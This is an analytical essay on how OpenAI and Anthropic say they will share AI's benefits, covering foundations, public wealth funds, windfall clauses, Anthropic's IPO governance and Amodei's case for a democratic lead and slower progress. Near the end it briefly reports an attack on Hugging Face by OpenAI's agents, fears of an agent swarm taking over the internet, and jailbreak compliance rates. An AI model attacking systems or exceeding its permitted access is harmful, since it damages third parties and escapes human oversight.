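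The change is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new wording matches the mission in the 2018 charter, which doesn't contain "safely" either, and the 2025 agreements added specific safety duties that the tax returns never imposed. The change could still matter, because the mission is now the only thing directors may consider when they make safety decisions. A mission to benefit humanity plainly rules out a catastrophe, but a director could also cite it in favour of releasing a risky model early because of the good the model might do.

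Under the agreements, OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. This is the only concession that would give the public regular information about what it has gained. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet published a report. None appears to have come out by early December, more than a month after the first anniversary of the restructuring on 28 October.

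### The Foundation's grants

The Foundation is the most direct way OpenAI's profits could reach people who own no shares in the company. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with about $167 billion in shares and rights to shares. That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025.

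In March 2026 the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September, so the planned minimum was about 0.5% of its wealth. A private foundation of that size would have to pay out 5%, or about $10 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation has a different legal status and the rule doesn't apply to it. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing.

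The Foundation has good reasons for some of the delay. Nearly all of its wealth is in shares of a company that is not yet publicly traded, and the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March. A charity that rushed to spend $10 billion with a new staff would probably waste much of it. The Foundation might also have more to give later if the shares keep rising. But the argument for waiting is less persuasive coming from people who expect AGI very soon, because some of the problems the Foundation wants to prevent could arrive before it spends the money.

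*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks. It set no deadline, and at $1 billion a year the spending would take 25 years. The OpenAI Foundation has since started work on public health data and on AI forecasts for smallholder farmers, which could help people far from California. It is also a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain objects that other technology companies appear to be paying for that work from their own profits.

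Even generous grants would be small if the money were divided among everyone on Earth. A billion dollars is about 12 cents per person, and the entire $200 billion stake is about $24. The Foundation could do far more by paying for things that many people can use at once, such as a new treatment. Otherwise, most of what humanity gets from OpenAI will have to come from the company's products, where the mission-only rule helps least.

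### American leadership and deals abroad

When OpenAI addresses the US government, it often names a narrower beneficiary than all of humanity. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a programme of huge data centres in the United States, and promised that it would secure American leadership in AI and bring economic benefits to the whole world. Two months later, in its proposals for the government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI called for policies that would help American-led AI prevail over AI built under the Chinese Communist Party. It has also proposed that AI companies give the US government a 5% stake.

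These statements can be consistent with the mission if an American lead is the best way to benefit everyone. OpenAI makes roughly that argument when it contrasts democratic AI with authoritarian AI. But OpenAI doesn't control how the United States would use its lead.

OpenAI's deals with other governments have the same ambiguity. Through OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, the company offers to help governments build local data centres and adapt ChatGPT to their languages and needs. This could benefit people outside the leading states. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread democratic AI in coordination with the US government, yet one of its first partners was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. The countries best placed to take part are those that can pay for data centres or attract investors who will.

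If Washington blocked such a deal, OpenAI would have to obey. The charter does not prevent this, because it commits OpenAI only to using whatever influence it has. A government that relied on OpenAI's models would therefore have to consider American policy as well as the company's intentions.

OpenAI (2026) restated its universal mission at the start of its June public policy agenda, which lists "democratization" first among its guiding principles. The agenda covers safety, young users, education, workers, deepfakes and energy. It supports global standards, but none of its main headings concerns sharing AI's economic gains with other countries.

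### OpenAI's case for scale

OpenAI argues that commercial success is how it will carry out its mission. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced the $110 billion investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, OpenAI wrote that giving everyone access to its products "requires three things: compute, distribution, and capital". Taylor adds that the more the company succeeds, the more money will be available to its charity. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman warns that a small group could hold power in the future. His remedy, which he gave on his blog, is to share the technology broadly so that "no one" has "the ring".

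Much of this is plausible. If cheap or free access were worth only $1 a month to each of 500 million people, they would gain $6 billion a year, six times what the Foundation planned to spend. A nonprofit that had stayed small to protect its mission could not have served that many people, just as the charity with the free translation app reached far fewer people than the company did.

The case for removing the profit cap is harder to assess. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion while the cap was in place, so capped returns didn't put off every investor. But the new investment of $110 billion in February 2026 was more than eight times as large and came only four months after the cap was removed. Fortune (2025) reported that the restructuring also lifted a separate restriction on raising capital, which dated from OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft, so we can't tell how much OpenAI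 would have raised if only that restriction had been lifted.

Scale also doesn't determine what OpenAI will charge once people depend on it. If competition weakened and the directors raised prices, most of the extra profit would go to shareholders other than the Foundation.

Those shareholders may soon include the general public. In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The new investors would have no say in choosing directors as long as the Foundation's special stock kept its present powers. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the stock will keep those powers and that the safety committee will keep its contractual rights after the listing.

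## Sharing AI profits: a fund for Americans or a promise to the world

OpenAI has also offered to give some of its shares directly to the American public. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested a 5% stake for the US government in talks with the Trump administration, and that the government might take 5% of other AI developers too. The talks were at an early stage, though OpenAI had first raised the idea more than a year before, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). The companies would donate the shares at no cost to taxpayers, and OpenAI might give as little as 1%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

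The shares would go into a public wealth fund, a state-run investment fund that spends its returns on the public or pays them out. OpenAI had called for one earlier in 2026, saying it would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", as quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). President Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public". According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred giving people ownership in advance, or "pre-distribution", to cash payments.

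Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates, but Anthropic was "sitting it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding long-term income support by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains.

The usual model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has invested part of the state's oil revenue since the 1970s and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, typically $1,000 to $2,000 in recent years. Alaska owned the oil and receives royalties in cash, which it spreads across many investments, so the dividend no longer depends on oil alone. A fund of donated AI shares, however, would start with no cash, and its value would depend on a few companies in one industry.

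### What 5% is worth

OpenAI's February 2026 fundraising valued the company at $840 billion. Five per cent of that is $42 billion, or about $123 for each of 342 million Americans. If the fund belonged to all 8.3 billion people on Earth, each person's share would be worth about $5.

The most recent valuation Deutscher gives for OpenAI is $852 billion, from March. That makes the 5% stake worth $42.6 billion, or $125 per American and still about $5 per person worldwide. At the $1 trillion that OpenAI reportedly hopes to reach when it lists on the stock market, the figures would be $146 and $6. Deutscher puts 5% of Anthropic at $48.25 billion. Using OpenAI's March valuation, the two stakes together would be worth about $266 per American, or $11 per person worldwide.

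The fund could pay every American $125 only once, because it would have to sell all its OpenAI shares to do so. If it instead spent 5% of the stake's value each year, it would pay out about $2.1 billion, or $6 per American. Even then, it would have to sell some shares or receive dividends, which companies that lose money rarely pay.

### The plan for a 50% stake

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own ten times as much. His bill, published in June 2026, would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on every AI company that sells more than $200 million a year, giving the public half of each company. Companies with other businesses would first have to separate them from their AI business. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

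If a 50% stake in these companies is worth $7 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $700 billion. That is about $2,050 per American as a one-time payment, or about $100 a year at the same payout rate. The number of participating companies therefore matters much more than OpenAI's exact valuation.

The promised $1,000 is doubtful, at least at first. The bill would forbid the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. The fund would own half the shares, so for it to receive $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay $700 billion to all their shareholders. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms are not profitable.

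The bill would also give the public a say in what the companies do. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful to Americans. OpenAI's reported proposal would mainly share the financial gains, and Sanders said he wanted to go further than Altman by letting the public "say no".

Both plans name Americans as the beneficiaries, which is harder to justify in Sanders's case. He argues that the public deserves a share because AI is based on "the collective knowledge of humanity", which is close to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from shared contributions. But that argument gives a novelist in Lagos as strong a claim as one in Vermont, and the bill would pay only Americans.

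Neither plan has become law. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. It could also face constitutional challenges, according to a congressional report cited in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). A voluntary donation would probably avoid most of these, but the government may still need an act of Congress to accept the shares. In June the plan had no legal mechanism, although the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, according to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026). In early October, Cameron's critical blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) still described the AI wealth fund as an idea that was "circulating". No company appears to have handed over any shares by early December.

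### Why a company would offer its shares

Altman has argued that a public stake is the best way to share the gains from AI, according to *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026). The article also reports that talks about the proposal came as political pressure was rising. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

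The gift could be cheap insurance against the tax. At the March valuation, a 50% tax would cost OpenAI's owners about $426 billion, and a 5% gift would cost them $42.6 billion. The gift would roughly pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the tax by ten percentage points. A purely self-interested company might therefore make the same offer, though this doesn't prove that Altman's stated reason is insincere.

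### A promise triggered by enormous profits

Under a windfall clause, a company would bind itself to share a set portion of its profits with the whole world if they became extraordinarily large. It would do this before anyone knew which company would succeed. Bostrom suggested something similar in *Superintelligence*, and Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020).

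The company would start paying once its annual profit reached a set share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. This share measures how dominant the company has become, whereas a fixed dollar threshold would become easier to reach with inflation and ordinary growth. The rate rises with profits, as in an income tax with brackets. The money is meant to benefit humanity broadly, but the proposal doesn't specify exactly who would distribute it or how.

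Suppose a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the company would start paying when its annual profit passed $120 billion, which very few companies have ever made. The 20% rate would start at $1.2 trillion.

If the company earned $3 trillion, it would owe 1% of $1.08 trillion and 20% of $1.8 trillion, a total of about $371 billion, or $45 for every person on Earth. The company would keep 88% of its profit. The table compares this with a 5% stake held by a US fund, generously assuming that the company pays out all its profit as dividends.

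| Annual profit | 5% stake: yearly income per American | Windfall clause: yearly payment per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $29 | $0.10 |
| $1 trillion | $146 | $1 |
| $3 trillion | $439 | $45 |

The windfall clause would raise more money than the fund once annual profit passed about $1.5 trillion, but it would divide it among 24 times as many people. Americans would get more from the fund in all three cases, while everyone else would get nothing from it.

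Signing should be easy for a company, because it costs nothing unless the company becomes one of the richest in history. For the same reason, a signature today is weak evidence of generosity. Getting the company to pay would be harder. By then it would be extremely powerful, and it might move profits to an affiliate that had never signed. Its home government could also tax the money first or stop it from leaving the country. A contract could give a named charity the right to sue the company, but Congress could still change the law.

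No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. The closest equivalent was the profit cap that OpenAI removed in 2025. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their own shares, but the pledge doesn't bind the company.

### When the gains are large enough to share

Both plans depend on AI making enough profit to be worth sharing. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2026), Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, modelled how productive AI would have to be before a government could fund a large payment to everyone. The paper uses $12,000 a year for each American adult as a yardstick, without recommending it. That payment would cost about 11% of GDP.

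In the model, machines can do 42% of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. AI makes the machines more productive, which increases the income of whoever owns them. The government then collects a share of that income through taxes or public ownership, after deducting the cost of running AI and complying with regulations. It can afford the payment if:

public share × (1 − cost share) × AI income as a share of GDP ≥ 11%

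Nayebi sets the public share at 14.5%, based on what American companies pay in federal corporate tax, and the cost share at 60%. On these figures, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive on automatable tasks as automation was before AI. If the public share rose to a third, the threshold would fall to 3.2. Full public ownership would lower it only to about 1.6, because each increase in the public share has a smaller effect than the last. Nayebi concludes that moderate public claims can achieve much of what nationalisation would.

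But the figure of 5.6 is not credible because it conflicts with the model's own inputs. With a public share of 14.5% and costs of 60%, the government receives 5.8 cents of each dollar of AI income. To raise 11% of GDP, it would need AI income of about 190% of GDP, which is impossible because that income is part of GDP. Even with a public share of one third, AI owners would have to receive about 83% of all income in the country.

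Correcting this strengthens Nayebi's broader point. At today's tax rate and the assumed costs, no improvement in AI could pay for the transfer, because the public share would have to be at least 27.5% even if AI earned the entire national income. Adding a 5% stake in every AI company to the existing tax would raise the public share to only about 19%, while a 50% stake would raise it to about 57%. Lower running costs or a smaller payment would make the test easier to pass.

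Competition also affects how much profit there is to share. When a few companies dominate the market, they make larger profits, and a government can tax or own part of them. Nayebi warns that this does not justify monopoly, since users may pay more and become dependent on a few suppliers. Foreign users would be worst off under an American fund because they would pay the higher prices without receiving the dividends.

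Nayebi's comparison of countries shows which governments could most easily collect money from AI. Nayebi cautions that being able to tax a firm does not give a state the only moral claim to value that comes from all over the world. If a Kenyan hospital pays an American company for an AI service, part of the profit comes from Kenya, even if the company books all of it in California. Kenya could try to tax the payment before it leaves the country. But Nayebi notes that companies can shift profits between jurisdictions, so countries that mainly import AI need reporting rules and coordinated audits to collect their share.

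### A regulator that owns shares

A government that owns part of an industry has a financial reason to regulate it gently. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the Sanders plan would also give the government a reason to keep the companies from ever failing. This conflict of interest could arise quickly. The day before the 5% proposal became public, the Commerce Department removed export controls it had imposed on an Anthropic model. If the government had owned a stake in Anthropic, it would have had a financial interest in that decision.

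One reply is that the government already gains from AI profits through corporate tax, which gives it a larger interest in them than a 5% stake would. But the size of the stake matters. Suppose a safety rule would cost AI companies $100 billion in value but prevent $30 billion of harm to Americans and $90 billion of harm to people abroad. The rule is worth having because it would prevent $120 billion of harm in total. A government that counted only the harm to Americans and the losses to its fund would still adopt the rule if it held a 5% stake, because the fund would lose only $5 billion. If it held a 50% stake, the fund would lose $50 billion, and the government would reject the rule.

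Sanders has two partial answers. His bill would ban the fund from bailing out AI companies, and the commission could use its votes to stop dangerous projects that a regulator might miss. Those votes would help only if the commissioners put safety above the dividend, which the public might well press them to protect. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of government stakes in general overlook the "civic dividends" of public ownership. Giving the fund no votes and making its managers independent of the regulator would reduce the conflict, but also give up the control that Sanders wants.

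### Whose shares OpenAI would give

OpenAI has not said whether it would issue new shares for the government or transfer existing ones, which might include some held by the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain objects that if the shares came from the Foundation, OpenAI's other investors would give up nothing, while investors in competing companies might have their holdings diluted.

If OpenAI issued new shares, every owner's holding would shrink by 5%, and the Foundation would lose about $10 billion of its nearly $200 billion stake. If the Foundation supplied the whole gift, it would lose $42.6 billion, more than a fifth of what it owns. Money that the Foundation, as a charity, must use for the benefit of all humanity would then belong to a fund for Americans. OpenAI could answer this objection by promising to issue new shares and compensating the Foundation for its loss. Not For Private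 Gain has asked the company to confirm that the stake will not come from the Foundation's assets.

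## Anthropic: humanity's benefit, a democratic lead and a stock market listing

Anthropic, the American frontier developer that makes the Claude models, stayed out of the talks about giving the government a stake in AI companies. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public instead. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026; Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that it was the largest stock market listing in history. The buyers got about 5% of the company and almost no say in its decisions.

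Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". Like OpenAI Group, it is a PBC, so its directors have the same balancing duty.

Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity rather than any one country, but it is much less clear about what humanity should receive. It doesn't entitle anyone to cheap access, an income or a vote. Developing AI is part of the purpose, so a director who wants to train a more powerful model can cite it as easily as one who wants to wait. Because the benefit is meant to be "long-term", directors can also ask people alive today to give something up for people who come later.

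### Who controls the company

Anthropic described its control structure in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed with the federal securities regulator on 26 October. The company has five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
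|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most shareholder matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
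| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who own no Anthropic shares and receive no part of its profits. The trust picks most of the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive, so in principle the trust could replace Amodei without consulting shareholders. Anthropic says it wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would affect people far beyond the company.

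When Anthropic filed, the trust had four members and an empty seat. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works to get medicines to people in poorer countries. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads the think tank CNAS, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The criticism seems fair, though a trustee who knows how medicines reach poor patients may be more useful for sharing AI's gains than a safety researcher.

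The founders decide most of what shareholders vote on, including who fills the remaining board seats. Their single share carries 50.1% of the vote, however many other shares the company issues. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. The share disappears if the founders' holding company has fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days.

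Selling a Delaware company normally requires the approval of both its directors and its shareholders. The directors whom Anthropic's trust has chosen can therefore block a takeover, and so can the founders, even if every other shareholder wants to sell. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors could refuse a high offer from a buyer they thought was wrong for the company.

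Outside shareholders can do little except sell their shares. Anthropic warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the company's customers have no more influence than these shareholders.

This protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but it doesn't remove the need to attract new ones. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The November share sale raised only about $79 billion for the company before fees, so Anthropic must grow very quickly or raise much more money.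 If it has to raise money, investors can decline to buy shares even though they have no useful vote.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's power has no end date, but others can override it. Under the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could do so, and the majority needed would increase as the technology became more powerful, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In June 2026 Fortune called this override a "kill switch" in an article about an academic paper that nevertheless preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's.

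Mowshowitz reads the October filing as now allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. If he is right, the power to override the trust has moved from outside investors to insiders. That should reassure anyone who feared that investors would dismantle the trust to increase profits. But the founders and most employees presumably also gain when the share price rises, and the trustees are supposed to be free of that interest.

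Suppose the trust's directors held back a new model and the share price fell by 10%. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price, and would lose about $2 billion on paper. The seven founders would then have a strong reason to ask the employees to help overrule the trust. They might not do it, since they designed the trust, but the trust can't stop them if the employees agree.

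### The founders' pledge and the company's fund

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the offer price, the pledged shares are worth about $112 billion in total. The pledge also weakens the founders' incentive to protect the share price. A founder who intends to keep the pledge would personally lose only about $400 million of that $2 billion, and charities would lose the rest.

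As reported, the pledge is a personal promise with no named recipient and no deadline. That makes it hard to enforce. No particular charity could complain about a delay, and a founder could keep the shares for decades without clearly breaking the pledge. The founders could also choose causes that do little for people outside the leading states.

The share structure at least makes the promise easier to keep. Founders of technology companies often keep their shares because they would lose control by selling or donating them. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's founders could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. This helps charities, but it also means people with a very small financial stake could keep control of the company.

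Anthropic has done more to carry out a separate promise. It has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company and worth $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its donation-matching programme also accounted for $2 billion of charges in the third quarter.

The fund and the founders' pledge together come to about $182 billion, or $22 for each person on Earth, close to the $24 per person that the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth in September. The main difference is who decides how to spend the money. A charity with a legal duty to humanity holds all of OpenAI's $24, while about $13 of Anthropic's $22 depends on the seven founders keeping their pledge.

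Anthropic has also told governments that it would pay its "fair share" if AI companies made transformative profits, according to The Decoder, though it would be easier to hold the company to this promise if it specified a percentage.

### How much room the promise leaves

Shortly before the listing, the Associated Press examined the filing in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), published by ABC News. Its main finding, based on interviews with outside experts, was that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Anthropic says its governance will protect the mission from financial pressure.

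The share structure largely prevents investors from forcing Anthropic to put profit first. But it doesn't define what benefiting humanity requires, so the people it protects also judge whether they have succeeded. If one board doubled the price of Claude in India to pay for safety research, and the next board halved it to reach more pupils, each could credibly claim to be pursuing humanity's long-term benefit, and nobody could show from the stated purpose that either was wrong.

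Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". She wondered whether Anthropic would relax its safeguards if it had to compete with Chinese models that refuse fewer requests. There is little precedent, because the other listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and their products don't raise comparable conflicts.

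### The argument for a democratic lead

Amodei described what he thinks humanity could gain from AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) summarises that essay as describing a future in which people had dealt with the risks and used AI "to raise the quality of life for everyone", with great advances in medicine and economic development. The 2024 essay also proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI and then offer the benefits to more and more countries in return for their support.

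Amodei gives a fuller version of this argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published in June 2026. A month earlier, the company had made a similar case in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China. The argument has six steps:

1. Powerful AI is coming soon. If recent trends continue for another year or two, a data centre will hold the equivalent of a country of geniuses.
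2. AI of that kind will be the main source of military and economic power. An army three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.
3. Authoritarian control of it would be especially dangerous, because AI could carry out the surveillance and repression for which rulers have always needed large numbers of willing people.
4. If democracies don't build it, authoritarian states will.
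5. Democracies should therefore get ahead and stay ahead, by sharing chips among themselves and denying them to adversaries.
6. They should share the benefits within their coalition and keep admitting new members, ideally until the whole world has joined.

Without the final step, sharing the benefits, this would be an ordinary allies-first policy. That step connects the policy to the good of humanity, but it is also the least developed part. Amodei specifies that the coalition should withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them. On sharing, he suggests trade policies that spread the gains among members, joint approval of new medicines, and coordinated projects that "could help" developing countries. He doesn't say how much members should share or what would happen if they changed their minds once they were ahead.

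Entry to the coalition is also conditional. Amodei would start with democracies and then admit other countries that meet the coalition's standards, while making it "less and less attractive" to stay outside. A nurse whose government rejected the terms could lose out even though she had no part in the decision. That counts against the plan under the argument from circumstances of birth. Amodei could answer that the coalition would deny adversaries chips but not medicines, and that an AI-designed drug could still reach her hospital, though he doesn't promise that it would.

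### Whether a Chinese lead is the danger

Anthropic presents good evidence that the Chinese government already uses AI in worrying ways. The authorities in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitored communications to control ethnic minorities. The Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Chinese companies also appear to do less safety work. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In one American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

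This is mostly evidence about how the Chinese government behaves, and much less about what a Chinese lead would change. Police don't need the world's best model to track people. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China gets comparable models in 2029 or 2030. That lead would delay more efficient repression inside China by a year or two, but wouldn't prevent it unless democracies used the time to change something else.

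The paper is also inconsistent about how likely China is to take the lead. Anthropic warns in the introduction that Chinese firms might overtake America, but in the detailed version of the bad scenario they are still a few months behind, roughly where Anthropic places them today. It also expects Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The paper therefore mainly describes the danger of a close race.

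The case for keeping a lead is strongest for cyberattacks, where a few months can matter a lot. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic gave selected partners early access in April 2026, and Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. A hostile government that had such a model first could have used the same bugs to break in. This supports keeping a lead in certain dangerous abilities, but a lead in translation or medical diagnosis would need a different justification.

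Amodei's argument also depends on democracies using their power well, which he doesn't take for granted. He wants the United States to ban fully autonomous weapons at home and stop agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk, and Anthropic has had a dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. He writes that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to governments or companies. In that case, a democratic lead is an improvement only if the checks he proposes exist by the time democracies gain it. Otherwise, people in other countries would depend on the restraint of a government they can't vote out.

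### Whether competing makes AI more dangerous

Anthropic agrees that a close race between countries would push companies to release models too quickly and make governments reluctant to regulate. Its solution is a longer lead over China. However, much of the pressure on American companies comes from one another, and a two-year lead over China wouldn't give Anthropic any lead over OpenAI.

Trying to lead may also provoke the race. The Decoder described the June essay as Cold War logic. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that this adversarial framing will lead to good outcomes. China's leaders would have an obvious reason to hurry if they believed that falling three years behind would be like having only swords to fight marines.

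Amodei replies that a careful company near the front can improve the whole industry, which he calls a "race to the top". Amodei (2026) explains how in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

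This is a plausible way for good practices to spread, although Amodei is describing his own company's success. He concedes that a leading company also speeds up everyone else, and that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading. The case for being at the front therefore depends on whether the leader's additional influence outweighs the extra speed. He doesn't estimate either effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that running both races isn't worthwhile, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

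### The proposal to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought earlier proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

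He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed immediately to the first step, whatever its competitors did.

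*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that both Altman and Musk responded favourably. Their approval alone required nothing of them, but OpenAI let four outside organisations begin similar work inside the company in November. Amodei says the White House has also encouraged such steps across the industry.

Slowing down seems to conflict with keeping a lead. If American companies were eight months ahead of China and slowed enough to lose six, they would be only two months ahead. Amodei nevertheless says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. In Mowshowitz's summary, he argues that the United States has other ways of holding China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic also says that Chinese companies keep up partly by copying the outputs of American models. If so, slower American progress would leave them less to copy, which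 gives Amodei's position some further support.

A bigger lead would also make the same delay easier to accept. A country 18 months ahead could spend six months on safety and still be a year ahead. The demands for a lead and for caution are therefore compatible if companies use the lead to work on safety, but they could just as easily use it to get further ahead.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A rule that slows every company down can benefit the leader by making it harder to catch.

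Amodei's proposals go some way towards meeting this objection. In June he had already asked for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, and for the government to have the power to block unsafe ones. In November he proposed legislation based on five principles:

- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders must test and audit them;
- evaluators must work inside the companies;
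- speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- the industry must pace its progress at the frontier.

He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from being sued for carelessness. These demands go beyond self-regulation. But Anthropic also plans to spend substantial sums promoting its legislative proposals, which would give it a good deal of influence over the rules that apply to it.

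Until there is a law, Anthropic sets its own pace, and it has been more hesitant about slowing down in what it tells investors than Amodei has been in his essays. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt the rest only if the whole industry does. He also finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A month earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

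The amended filing of 2 November makes the choice more urgent. In it, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently" reach the point that its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, define as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The process Amodei wants to limit may therefore soon speed up at his own company.

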